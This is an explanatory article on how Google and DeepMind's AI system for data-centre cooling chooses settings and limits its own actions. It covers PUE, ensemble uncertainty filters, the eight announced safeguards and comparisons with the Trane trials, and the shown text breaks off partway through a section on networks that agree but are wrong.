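# How Google's AI-controlled data-centre cooling limits its own actions

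## The cooling plant and the AI system that advised its operators

In August 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that an AI system was running the cooling equipment in several Google data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described software that picks new settings for the equipment and sends them to the plant without needing a person's approval. The servers in these buildings run Google Search, Gmail and YouTube, and they overheat if the cooling fails. The software also learned its behaviour from data, so nobody could tell from its code which settings it would choose. Google therefore built safeguards around it. Gamble and Gao called the system the first of its kind, which makes those safeguards an early example of how to limit what a learned controller can do with heavy machinery.

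The system grew out of an earlier one, from 2016, that only gave advice. Both make more sense with some knowledge of the plant.

### From the server to the outside air

Almost all the electricity a server uses ends up as heat. Fans push the hot air across coils filled with cold water. The cooled air returns to the servers, and the water carries the heat away. The chiller plant then cools the water by passing its heat to the outside air.

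*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a closely related DeepMind controller, describes how a cooling plant usually works. A chiller works like a large refrigerator. Its compressor moves heat from the building's water into a second loop of water, called the condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to outdoor cooling towers, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. Big plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly so that one can fail without stopping the rest.

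Compressors use a lot of electricity, and in cool weather a plant can often do without them. In this mode, called free cooling, the towers cool the building's water, usually through a heat exchanger that keeps the two water loops separate. Whether it works depends on the wet-bulb temperature, roughly the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool water. According to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's 2024 *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, free cooling suits places where the wet-bulb temperature stays below 55°F (13°C) for at least 3,000 hours a year.

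### Setpoints and the rules that choose them

Operators control a chiller by giving it a setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature of 42°F (about 6°C). A small controller inside the machine then adjusts how hard the compressor works until the water reaches that temperature. Other setpoints control the tower water and the flow through the pumps. Operators also decide what to turn on or off, such as how many chillers to run.

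In most plants, these choices follow a set of hand-written rules. Luo and colleagues call this the Sequence of Operations, the industry's name for rule-based control. The rules are based on physics and past experience, and they keep a plant running safely. Finding the rules that use the least energy is much harder, because the machines affect one another.

Colder condenser water requires more fan power in the towers but lets the chillers run more efficiently, and in some situations the chillers save more energy than the fans add. An operator who switches equipment off to save energy can also end up using more. At one of the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, one chiller used less energy than two when the building had a small amount of heat to remove, but two used less than one when the load was four times as large. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two towers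 with their fans at half speed need, in the ideal case, only a quarter of the fan power of one tower at full speed.

A single change can affect the whole plant. Gao's 2014 paper, *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, gives the example of a new temperature target for the cold aisle, the space from which the servers draw their air. The new target shifts the load on chillers, towers, heat exchangers and pumps, and the efficiency of each changes nonlinearly. The weather and the servers' workload also keep changing, as does the condition of the plant. Luo and colleagues mention heat exchangers that slowly clog with scale and dirt, and temperature sensors that drift out of calibration. Rules that were well tuned one year may fit badly a few years later.

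Operators also cannot test every combination of settings. Jim Gao, the mechanical engineer behind the 2014 paper and a co-author of the 2018 announcement, gives a simplified example in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. Ten machines with ten possible settings each have 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, combinations. Trying each one for five minutes would take about 95,000 years, and a real plant has more machines and more settings.

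### Two measures of efficiency

The industry's usual yardstick is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

If a site's servers use 100 megawatt-hours over some period and the whole site uses 112, its PUE is 1.12. The 0.12 above the ideal of 1.0 is overhead, which covers cooling, electrical losses, lighting and everything else that is not computing. Google's average across its data centres fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, and Gao noted that progress was slowing as the standard improvements ran out. Google now reports an average of 1.09 in *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, against an industry average of 1.56.

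PUE is a ratio, so it doesn't measure a site's total energy use or how much useful work the servers do with that energy. It also combines the energy used for cooling with losses that no cooling controller can reduce.

Kilowatts per ton measures the efficiency of the cooling system alone. It is the electrical power the system draws for each ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kilowatts. NREL treats 1.1 kilowatts per ton as standard, 0.8 as good and 0.6 as better. At 0.6, a plant uses 0.6 kilowatts of electricity to remove about 3.5 kilowatts of heat. Google used PUE for its 2016 results and kilowatts per ton for its 2018 results, so the percentages from the two years measure different things.

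### Gao's 2014 model

Gao began working on the problem in the part of the week Google set aside for engineers' own projects. Google's data centres already recorded thousands of sensor readings, and Gao used them to train a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training means showing the network past examples and adjusting those numbers until its output is close to what actually happened. The input was a description of the plant at one moment, and the output was the PUE. The network learned the pattern from the records, so nobody had to write down how towers, pumps and weather interact.

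The network had 19 inputs, including the servers' power draw, the number of pumps, towers and chillers running, pump speeds, several temperature setpoints, and outdoor conditions such as wind direction. It had five hidden layers of 50 units each. Gao trained it on 70% of 184,435 samples, taken at five-minute intervals over roughly two years, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

On the test data, the average error was 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.005. *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014), Google's public announcement of the work, described this as 99.6% accuracy, since 0.004 is about 0.4% of a PUE of 1.1. That percentage makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because PUE cannot fall below 1.0 and only the overhead above that can be improved. Measured against an overhead of 0.1, the same error is 4%. Gao also shuffled the samples before dividing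 them, so many test samples were taken only minutes before or after samples in the training data. Predicting PUE in an unfamiliar season or with an untried combination of settings is harder.

Gao reported that the prediction errors grew at PUE values above 1.14, where examples were scarce. He added that quite different sets of internal numbers can fit the same data equally well, and left it to the analyst and the operator to judge the predictions.

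Still, the model was good enough to be useful, though people chose what to simulate and what to do with the results. It predicted that raising two water temperature setpoints by 3°F would lower the PUE by about 0.005. Google ran a site that way for three weeks and compared the result with a year and a half of earlier operation under similar load and weather. The drop appeared when the cooling towers were working alone, but not when the chillers were also running. Gao attributed this to the towers already being at full capacity by the time the chillers start. On another occasion, Google had to move about 40% of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days, and staff combined the model's simulations with their own knowledge to find settings that lowered the PUE by about 0.02.

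### The 2016 recommendation system

DeepMind joined the work in 2016, after Gao wrote to Mustafa Suleyman at the company. Gao suggested treating a data centre as a game to optimise, like the board game Go, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo had played. The resulting system searched for good settings itself and recommended them to the operators.

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe its main parts. In place of one neural network the team trained an ensemble, a group of networks that all predict the same quantity. The members differ slightly. In the controller of Luo and colleagues, for instance, each network starts from different random numbers and receives the data in a different order. Evans, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks*, a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, suggest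 giving each network a different sample of the data or a different internal structure. (A patent sets out what an inventor wants to protect, which may be more or less than what Google ran.)

The benefit follows from Gao's remark that different networks can fit the same records equally well. The members of an ensemble tend to agree where records are plentiful, but where records are sparse they fill the gaps differently, so their predictions spread out. If three networks predict a PUE of 1.10, 1.10 and 1.11 for some combination of settings, there is some reason to trust the figure. If they predict 1.04, 1.11 and 1.19, the average is similar but deserves far less trust. Evans and Gao do not mention whether the 2016 system used this spread.

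The first ensemble predicted the average future PUE. Two more predicted the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour. The team used these predictions to simulate the recommended settings and make sure they would not push the plant past its operating limits, a safeguard that depended on the predictions being accurate.

Google tested the system at a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off. On the day Evans and Gao chose as typical, the PUE dropped sharply when the recommendations came on, stayed low, and jumped back up when they went off. Their graph labels the low stretch "ML Control", but people were still entering the settings. Evans and Gao report that the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, which amounted to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, and that the site reached its lowest PUE ever.

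The two percentages describe the same saving against different totals. If 40% of the cooling energy equals 15% of the overhead, cooling must have made up 15/40, or three-eighths, of the overhead. Evans and Gao do not give the site's actual PUE, but a start at 1.12 makes a fair illustration:

| For every 100 units of computing energy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Other overhead | 7.5 | 7.5 |
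| Total overhead | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| PUE | 1.12 | 1.102 |

In this example, the site's total energy use falls by 1.6%. That is a lot of electricity at Google's scale, but far less than the 40% in the headline.

The on/off design is sensible because it compares the plant with itself under similar weather and load, and a sudden jump at each switch is hard to attribute to anything else. But Evans and Gao published few details. They do not state how many days the test lasted or how much the saving varied, and they write "up to 40 percent" in one place and "consistently" 40% in another. They refer to a single data centre, although Gao later spoke of "a couple". The figure is best read as a test result from one site. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still treats the figure as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such numbers are not always comparable and may be of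 little use to other operators estimating their own savings.

In this arrangement, called recommendation mode, the system's advice took effect only when a person acted on it. Gao's recollections suggest that this protection was weaker than it sounds. Gao recalls sitting with plant operators at a site in Iowa, looking at recommendations that they all thought were wrong, and trying them anyway. Energy use fell. The operators could refuse any setting, but their experience told them to reject the most valuable advice, so they could not tell a clever setting from a bad one by experience alone. Gao says the plant's existing limits stayed in force throughout, including those on temperatures, minimum pump speeds and how quickly a chiller could switch on and off.

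The operators told Google they had learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment rather than less, which fits the arithmetic of fan speeds. But Gao remembers them growing tired of checking their email every 15 minutes or so for the next instructions and then typing in the values by hand. Gamble and Gao said applying the advice took "too much operator effort and supervision", and the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

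## The five-minute control loop and its eight safeguards

DeepMind was considering automatic control by January 2017. In the patent it filed that month, Evans and colleagues mention that the software could either show its settings to an operator or apply them without human interaction. On 26 April 2017, Google filed a provisional patent application for connecting a machine-learning system directly to an industrial plant's controls. A provisional application is a placeholder that secures an early filing date.

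Direct control seems to have begun in the autumn of 2017, most of a year before the announcement on 17 August 2018. The announcement's performance graph starts in September 2017, and Gamble and Gao describe its first value as the result at the initial launch of autonomous control. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centres, said managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving an AI more control.

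### What each source can prove

The announcement is the only detailed account of the system Google ran. It lists the safeguards Google said it had and describes roughly what each was for. But it is a company's short description of its own product, and it leaves out most of the engineering, including the number of networks, their inputs, the level of uncertainty that counted as too high, and the values of the safety limits.

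The patent filings have the opposite weakness, with plenty of engineering detail but no proof that Google used it. The January 2017 patent, here called the selection patent, covers how software chooses settings. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), here called the integration application, covers the next step, in which a plant's control system receives those settings and decides whether to adopt them. It was published in June 2022 but belongs to the chain that began with the provisional application of April 2017. US rules do not allow a filing of this type to add new technical content to its parent, so the description should date back at least to the international filing of April 2018, four months before the announcement.

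There are good reasons to connect the integration application with the deployed system. Its inventors include Gamble and Gao, as well as Amanda Gasparik, whom Google's own copy of the announcement lists as a co-author (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*), and Daniel Fuenffinger, the data-centre operator whom the announcement quotes. The application also gives the selection patent as an example of a system that could supply the settings. But it describes many of its features with "may", "optionally" or "in some implementations", so it is much stronger evidence of what the team had designed than of what the team installed.

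The numbers come from Luo and colleagues, who call their core algorithm "similar" to the one in Google's data centres. Jerry Luo is also an inventor on the integration application. Their controller ran in the Trane trials, which were live tests in two non-Google facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. Its task was harder in some respects because it controlled several chillers, chose the number of pumps and had to stay within far more limits. Demand for cooling in a commercial building also changes with the number of people inside, while in a Google data centre it stays fairly stable. Luo and colleagues added hand-written rules and other adjustments to handle these differences. Their figures show how a controller of this type works, but they are not figures for Google's own system.

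### One cycle

A five-minute cycle means 288 decisions a day for each plant. Operators had already struggled with one decision every 15 minutes or so and could not realistically have approved each one at the new pace, so the safeguards had to work without them.

The cycle begins when software in the cloud receives a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. The predictions don't have to use every reading. In the Trane trials, Luo and colleagues chose 50 of the 176 available measurements. If a reading was briefly missing, their software could substitute a recent value from the same sensor.

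The software then lists candidate actions. Each one is a complete combination of settings, which the patents call a "setting slate". Evans and colleagues give an example with a cooling-tower setpoint of 68 degrees, a bypass valve turned to 27 degrees, a condenser pump running at 500 revolutions per minute, and 10 cooling units switched on. For each candidate, neural networks use the snapshot to predict how much energy the plant would use and what temperatures would follow.

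The software then drops candidate actions that break a safety limit, those predicted to break one, and those whose effects are too uncertain. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. Luo and colleagues gave their software one minute to decide, so that it would act on fresh readings.

Gao and colleagues describe a proxy that then passes the chosen settings from the cloud to the plant, using a protocol such as Modbus, a common standard for communication between industrial machines. The AI system can also send a heartbeat, a signal that confirms the connection is still working.

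At the plant, the local controller checks the settings against its own limits. It applies them if they pass, and rule-based control can take over if they don't. In the Trane trials, the building's own system could also modify an action before passing it to the equipment. The plant then sends new sensor readings to the cloud, and the cycle starts again.

The AI only sets targets, and the machines' own controllers keep working towards them between cycles without help from the cloud. This makes a five-minute interval workable, but the AI cannot respond to anything that goes wrong between decisions.

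### Billions of combinations and 100,000 candidates

Gamble and Gao put the number of potential actions in the billions. Luo and colleagues scored about 100,000 at each step. The figures sound incompatible, but they count different things, as the 12 settings at one of the Trane sites show:

| Setting | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature of chillers 1, 2 and 3 (three settings) | 40 to 52°F each |
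| Chillers running with their compressors on | 0 to 3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Condenser water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Chillers used for free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52°F |

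Five of these settings are counts of machines, which combine in 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 ways. The other seven are temperatures, flows and pressures that can take many values, so the software has to pick a limited number to try. With four values for each, there are 432 × 4<sup>7</sup>, or about 7 million, combinations, in line with the "order of 10M" that Luo and colleagues report. With ten values for each, there are 4.3 billion. Google's system had fewer kinds of setting to control, but finer steps would still produce billions of combinations. In an example from Evans and colleagues, the software divides a valve's position into steps of 0.05, which makes 21 possible positions. Seven settings divided that finely have 1.8 billion combinations.

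Luo and colleagues reduce the number of possible combinations of settings before any neural network evaluates them. For each continuous setting, the software samples values between the smallest and largest change allowed in one step. It takes many values close to the current setting, for fine adjustment, and a few further away. It then builds combinations one setting at a time. Before adding the next setting, it discards any combination that breaks an action constraint, which is a limit on the settings themselves. This avoids spending time on millions of combinations that could never be used.

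If more than 100,000 candidates would remain, the software keeps each one with a probability of 100,000/*N*, where *N* is the number without the cap. With 400,000 candidates, for example, each has a one-in-four chance of reaching the networks. The best one may well be discarded, which reduces the energy savings but doesn't make the chosen action less safe, because every remaining candidate still has to pass the later checks.

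It isn't clear which approach Google used in 2018. Gamble and Gao write that the AI calculates its confidence for every potential action. Taken literally, this means that the networks scored billions of combinations every five minutes. The selection patent describes a similar method, in which the software generates every possible combination and uses neural networks to remove those likely to break a limit. But Gamble and Gao may have been loosely describing a system that ruled out most combinations in advance, as the one in the Trane trials did.

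### The prediction model

The AI bases all its decisions on predictions. For each candidate, the 2022 model takes the 50 measurements and the 12 settings as input and makes 25 predictions. One is for energy use, and the other 24 are for plant conditions that have limits, such as water temperatures and flow rates. Luo and colleagues call these limits observation constraints.

The model looks 15 minutes ahead, or three cycles. For a decision at time *t*, it learns to predict:

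- energy: the average power the plant draws between *t* and *t* + 15 minutes
- a condition with an upper limit: the highest reading between *t* and *t* + 15 minutes
- a condition with a lower limit: the lowest reading between *t* and *t* + 15 minutes

Averages would be misleading for checking the limits. If some water must not exceed 45°F and the next three readings would be 43, 47 and 44°F, their average would be within the limit at 44.7°F, even though the highest reading would exceed it by two degrees.

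The model is an ensemble of ten networks, and the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. With 100,000 candidates, each decision requires a million network evaluations. Each network has several parts with their own inputs. A part that predicts water flow may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings from around the pump, whereas predicting energy use requires almost every setting.

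A fifteen-minute prediction is too short for some decisions. At the Trane sites, a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. Deciding to turn one off therefore required predicting whether the remaining chillers could cope for that long, which the model could not do. Luo and colleagues instead used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run. The 2016 recommendation system predicted an hour ahead. Google has not published how far ahead the 2018 system predicted.

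Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on the data gathered up to then. This lets the controller adapt to changes in the plant and the weather. It also means that each day's model differs slightly from the one that ran safely the day before, so a test of one version only partly covers the next.

A model can predict energy use accurately and still be useless for choosing settings. They first trained theirs on records from rule-based control, in which many settings hardly ever changed. The networks could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the building's load alone, and their predictions often stayed the same when the settings changed.

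To detect the problem, the team wrote a few dozen tests based on relationships that engineers already understood. One test varied only the number of running chillers, to check whether predicted energy use changed by about the right amount. The combined test score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team also chose the inputs more carefully. Eventually it trained only on data from periods when the AI was in control, because those data covered a much wider variety of settings, even though there was about ten times as much data from rule-based control.

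Gamble and Gao don't mention tests of this kind, though they report the amount of training data. Their graph shows it growing from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018. One example every five minutes would give only about 105,000 a year for each plant, so the increase would have required nearly 800 plants. Google must have sampled more often or counted examples in some other way, so the total is weak evidence of how many different situations the training data covered.

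### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms, in no particular order. Arranged by where they act in the cycle, they are:

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Announced purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | In the cloud, during selection | Apply only actions in which the AI has high confidence |
| Two-layer verification | In the cloud, then again at the plant before application | Check the chosen settings against two sets of safety limits |
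| Constant communication | Between the cloud and the plant | Keep the AI and the physical equipment in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Throughout AI control | Make sure the AI does not violate safety limits |
| Automatic failover | After a violation | Take the plant out of AI control and into a neutral state |
| Smooth transfer | During a failover | Prevent sudden changes to the equipment |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | After AI control ends | Run the plant by rule-based control |
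| Human override | At any time | Let operators overrule the AI |

The eight mechanisms amount to fewer than eight separate barriers. Failover, smooth transfer and the backup rules are all parts of the return to ordinary control, which monitoring helps to trigger. If the backup rules were faulty, a perfect failover would not help much. Constant communication is not a check on the settings, although losing contact can be a reason to stop using them.

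Only uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification automatically screen a setting before the equipment receives it. An operator can also step in, but the system makes a new decision every five minutes, so most settings will take effect before anyone has considered them. The remaining safeguards mainly limit the damage after something has gone wrong.

Gamble and Gao also describe a restriction that is not on the list. They limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This may have been one of the more important protections, since a controller that can make only modest changes has fewer ways to cause trouble. But it also makes a good safety record in 2018 weaker evidence that the same software would be safe with a wider range.

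### Reinforcement learning or predictive control?

Published accounts disagree about what kind of algorithm Google used. In reinforcement learning, software takes actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. In model-predictive control, software uses a model of the system it controls to plan the series of actions predicted to best meet its objective. It carries out the first action, takes new readings and plans again. Google's loop resembles both, because it makes predictions before it acts and keeps learning from new data.

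The announcement never uses the term "reinforcement learning", but MIT Technology Review did on the same day, describing the method as trial and error and comparing it to AlphaGo. The patent filings do not settle whether the system uses reinforcement learning. Evans and colleagues mention supervised learning, in which a network learns from past examples with known answers, and also a "reinforcement learning loop" with a delayed reward. Gao and colleagues present reinforcement learning as one possible way to train the model. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), by researchers at Google and DeepMind, includes a data centre among the real-world tasks that inspired the work, but it refers to the 2016 recommendation system.

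Rawat (2026) takes a stricter view in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, which accepts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. The survey isn't entirely consistent, since it also describes the Trane work as building on "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes Google's 2016 result as neural-network recommendations, and its example of predictive control at Google is a different system.

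*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes that other system, a Google controller for the fans and water valves that regulate air on the server floor. The controller learned a simple linear model of the building from about three hours of random adjustments within a safe range, then planned new settings every 30 seconds. Lazic and colleagues call this both model-predictive control and an application of reinforcement learning, which makes the labels harder to distinguish. They describe DeepMind's work as complementary, saying it used a predictive model of PUE to improve efficiency by adjusting the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers and the setpoints for injecting chilled water.

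Predictive control and reinforcement learning are easier to tell apart by what their models predict than by whether they need a detailed physical model of each building. The server-floor controller, which uses predictive control, plans a series of future settings and predicts how the building will respond to them. The networks in the Trane trials receive only the next action, and they learn from the records how much energy the plant used afterwards, under whatever settings followed. Luo and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning partly because, they say, predictive control needs a detailed physical model of each building, but the server-floor controller had no such model.

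In reinforcement learning, this kind of prediction is called an action value. The Trane controller used it to choose better actions, collected data on the results and was retrained the next day, which is called policy iteration. On about 5% of decisions, it tried a promising action whose effects were less certain, to learn from the outcome. Many reinforcement-learning systems use a second network to propose actions. Luo and colleagues searched through candidate actions instead, because it is difficult to train a network whose proposals always respect a long list of limits.

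The name therefore reasonably fits the Trane controller, and it probably fits Google's 2018 controller too, because DeepMind's own researchers call the core algorithms similar. Rawat is right that this similarity doesn't confirm it. For safety, the label matters less than whether the 2018 system experimented in working data centres. If it did, some of the settings it applied were partly tests, and the safeguards had to limit the harm from any that turned out badly. The selection patent includes an exploration mode that favours uncertain actions. Gamble and Gao don't mention one, and their rule of eliminating low-confidence actions would have allowed little exploration.

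## How uncertainty removes or marks down an action

Google's public description of how uncertainty rules out an action is only a few lines long. Gamble and Gao write that the AI drops any action if it has low "confidence that this is a good action". They don't define confidence or give a formula or threshold for it.

The word "good" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an action saves energy or that it keeps the plant within its limits, and the AI may be sure of one but not the other. The selection patent and the 2022 paper on the Trane trials are more specific. Both compare the predictions of several neural networks, but they use the comparison differently.

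### Resampled records and two rankings

Evans and colleagues train each network on its own set of records. They create these sets, ten in their example, by sampling with replacement from one set of historical records. The software picks each record at random from the full original set, so some records appear several times in a training set and others not at all. A training set the same size as the original contains about 63% of the original records.

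For each candidate action, the software calculates the mean of the predicted PUEs and their standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical prediction lies from the mean. This standard deviation is the ensemble disagreement. The software can ignore it and choose the lowest mean, or it can use one of two rankings:

- pessimistic score = mean PUE + λ × disagreement
- optimistic score = mean PUE − λ × disagreement

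Here λ is a fixed number chosen in advance, and the lowest score ranks first. In the earlier example, the predicted PUEs were 1.10, 1.10 and 1.11 for one combination of settings and 1.04, 1.11 and 1.19 for another. With λ = 1, their pessimistic scores are about 1.11 and 1.17, so the first combination ranks first. Their optimistic scores are about 1.10 and 1.05, so the second ranks first. The pessimistic ranking is for everyday use, and the optimistic one is for exploring actions that might turn out well.

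The patent uses separate networks to remove candidate actions likely to break a safety limit. Evans and colleagues allow several networks for each limit and combine their outputs into a final score, but they don't specify how, or whether disagreement between the networks counts against an action. Their only formulas for uncertainty therefore change an action's rank without removing it, whereas the announcement describes removing actions.

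### A filter and a penalty

The controller in the Trane trials used disagreement for both purposes. For each candidate, its ten networks produced a mean and a standard deviation for energy use and for each of the 24 plant conditions with limits. Luo and colleagues first applied a filter. A candidate stayed in the running only if, for every condition with an upper limit:

predicted value + α × disagreement ≤ limit

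The number α controlled how cautious the filter was, and it was set to 1. For a lower limit, such as a minimum flow, the same margin applied in the other direction. The filter removed any candidate that failed even one test.

The software then gave each remaining candidate a score and normally chose the lowest:

score = predicted energy use + α × disagreement about energy use

Once the filter removes an action, the system cannot choose it, however much energy it would save. The score only marks an action down for uncertainty, so the system can still choose that action if its predicted saving is large enough. With α = 1, an extra kilowatt of disagreement counts the same as an extra kilowatt of predicted power.

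This difference makes sense because a wrong energy prediction wastes some electricity, while a wrong temperature prediction may lead the plant to break a limit. Luo and colleagues considered treating violations as a penalty to weigh against energy use, but found it very hard to set specific values for it. They also concluded that nobody could guarantee that future readings would stay within the limits. They settled on a filter that works if the predictions are correct, and used disagreement as a margin in case they aren't.

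The energy penalty also helps with a problem that arises whenever software picks the best of many predictions. Among 100,000 candidates, some will have low predicted energy use only because the networks have underestimated it, and a search for the lowest prediction will tend to select them. These errors are more likely where records are sparse, which is also where the networks' predictions should differ more. Luo and colleagues describe the penalty as a way of keeping the controller close to actions that appear often in its records.

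Neither step removes an action just because its effects are uncertain. Suppose the networks predict a water temperature of 38 ± 5°F and the only limit is a maximum of 45°F. The filter compares the top of that range, 43°F, with the limit and lets the action through, even though the predictions vary widely. Gamble and Gao's rule, taken literally, would remove it. Google's system may have had a separate cut-off for disagreement between the networks, or the announcement may have simplified a filter like this one.

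### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The water must not exceed 45°F, α is 1, and the figure after each ± sign is the disagreement.

| Candidate | Predicted temperature | Temperature plus disagreement | Passes the filter? | Predicted power | Power plus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 44.5°F | Yes | 500 ± 40 kW | 540 kW |
| B | 44.0 ± 1.4°F | 45.4°F | No | 480 ± 20 kW | 500 kW |
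| C | 44.4 ± 0.2°F | 44.6°F | Yes | 515 ± 10 kW | 525 kW |

The filter removes B because the ten networks disagree by 1.4°F, so two or three of them would typically predict a temperature above the limit. Software that ignored the disagreement would choose B, which has the coldest water and the lowest power use.

If the software used only the filter, it would choose A, because 500 kW is less than 515 kW. When it also applies the energy penalty, it chooses C, whose predicted power use is slightly higher but much more certain.

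Without the filter, the software would still choose B, because B's power use is the lowest even after the penalty, at 500 kW. The networks' prediction that B saves energy is fairly certain. Their prediction of whether B keeps the water cold enough is uncertain, and the energy score doesn't include water temperature.

C's predicted power use is 35 kW, or about 7%, higher than B's. If B would have stayed within the limit, choosing C out of caution would lose that saving unnecessarily.

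The choice of α matters as much as the predictions. If α is below about 0.71, B passes the filter and wins. Between about 0.71 and 3, C wins. Above 3, the filter removes all three candidates, and the controller has to hand the plant back to rule-based control. Google has not published an equivalent of α for its own system, so outsiders cannot tell how cautious its filter was.

### Trying uncertain actions on purpose

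A controller that always avoids uncertain actions never learns what they do. If the networks' predictions for an action differ because the plant has never run that way, avoiding the action leaves the predictions just as uncertain.

For this reason, Luo and colleagues reversed the energy penalty on about 5% of decisions. With a decision every five minutes, that is about 14 a day, or one every 100 minutes on average. On these steps, the score becomes:

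score = predicted energy use − α × disagreement about energy use

Uncertainty now counts in an action's favour. The software also draws a candidate at random instead of always choosing the one with the lowest score. Each candidate's probability is proportional to e<sup>−β × score</sup>, where β is 0.01, so candidates with lower scores are more likely to be drawn.

In the worked example, A's score falls to 460 and C's to 505. If the scores are in kilowatts, A has a 61% chance of selection and C has 39%. The energy penalty had put A behind C, but A is now more likely to be chosen because its power use could turn out to be much lower than predicted. With such a low β, a candidate that scores 100 kW lower than another is only about 2.7 times as likely to be selected, so the software will often pick a candidate other than the one with the lowest score.

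The software cannot choose B even when it explores, because the filter runs before it decides whether to explore. It therefore experiments only with actions that the networks predict will stay within the limits, with the margin included. This makes exploration much safer than choosing settings at random. But if the plant has rarely run with a combination of settings, the temperature predictions for it may be as unreliable as the energy predictions.

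If the action uses less energy than expected, the retrained controller can choose it in normal operation from the next day. If it uses more, the networks learn that too, and the cooling system will have run on poor settings for a few minutes.

It is not public whether Google's 2018 system used exploration. Luo and colleagues include exploration in their outline of the core algorithm and don't list it among the differences from Google's system. But the announcement's rule against low-confidence actions suggests that Google's system did not explore, unless "confidence" referred only to staying within the safety limits.

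### What the disagreement leaves out

In a prediction written as 44.2 ± 0.3°F, the 0.3 describes only how much the predictions of ten networks differ. It isn't a known margin of error, though it is written like one, or the probability that the networks are wrong.

Even if the disagreement matched the real errors perfectly, α = 1 would be a modest margin. If the errors follow a bell curve, an action that only just passes the filter would break the limit about one time in six. With α = 3, it would do so about one time in 740. Actions close to the limit may also be common, because warmer water usually takes less energy to produce. Luo and colleagues mention occasions when their controller was aiming for the warmest water possible under a 45°F limit, but they considered a small amount of violation acceptable.

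In practice, the disagreement between the networks leaves out part of the error. Luo and colleagues based their ensemble on a method from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The paper, by three DeepMind researchers, came out weeks before DeepMind filed the selection patent. In that method, each network predicts an expected value and how much actual results will vary around it. The networks in the Trane trials predicted only the expected value, and the controller relied on the spread between their predictions.

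Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had tested this simpler approach, which was already common, on an artificial problem with 20 noisy data points. In that test, it measured uncertainty less well than networks that also learned the variation.

Disagreement between the networks doesn't measure how much individual results vary with the weather and the load. This matters most when there are plenty of records, because the networks then agree closely about the average result. Suppose all ten networks predict a peak temperature very close to 44.9°F, with a disagreement of 0.05°F. Adding the two gives 44.95°F, which is under the 45°F limit, so the action passes the filter. But if the actual peak varies around 44.9°F with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, it will exceed 45°F about 42% of the time. More data of the same kind would make the networks agree more closely but wouldn't reduce this variation.

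The models also disagree for different reasons in the patent and the 2022 paper. The patent's models are trained on resampled records, so their disagreement mainly shows how much the predictions depend on which records were available. The networks in the 2022 paper's Trane trials all learned from the same records, so their disagreement reflects chance in the training process.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the two effects separately. Chance in training accounted for most of the uncertainty that more data could reduce, so leaving out the resampling may lose little. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that resampling made their results worse. But Jain and Bates studied classification, in which a network sorts inputs into categories, and their finding may not hold for predicting temperatures and power use.

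### Networks that agree and are wrong

A more serious problem arises when all the networks make the same mistake, because they then disagree little and the filter adds almost no margin.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which discusses networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement between networks does not directly compare a situation with the training records. Disagreement reveals an unfamiliar situation only if the networks happen to respond to it differently.

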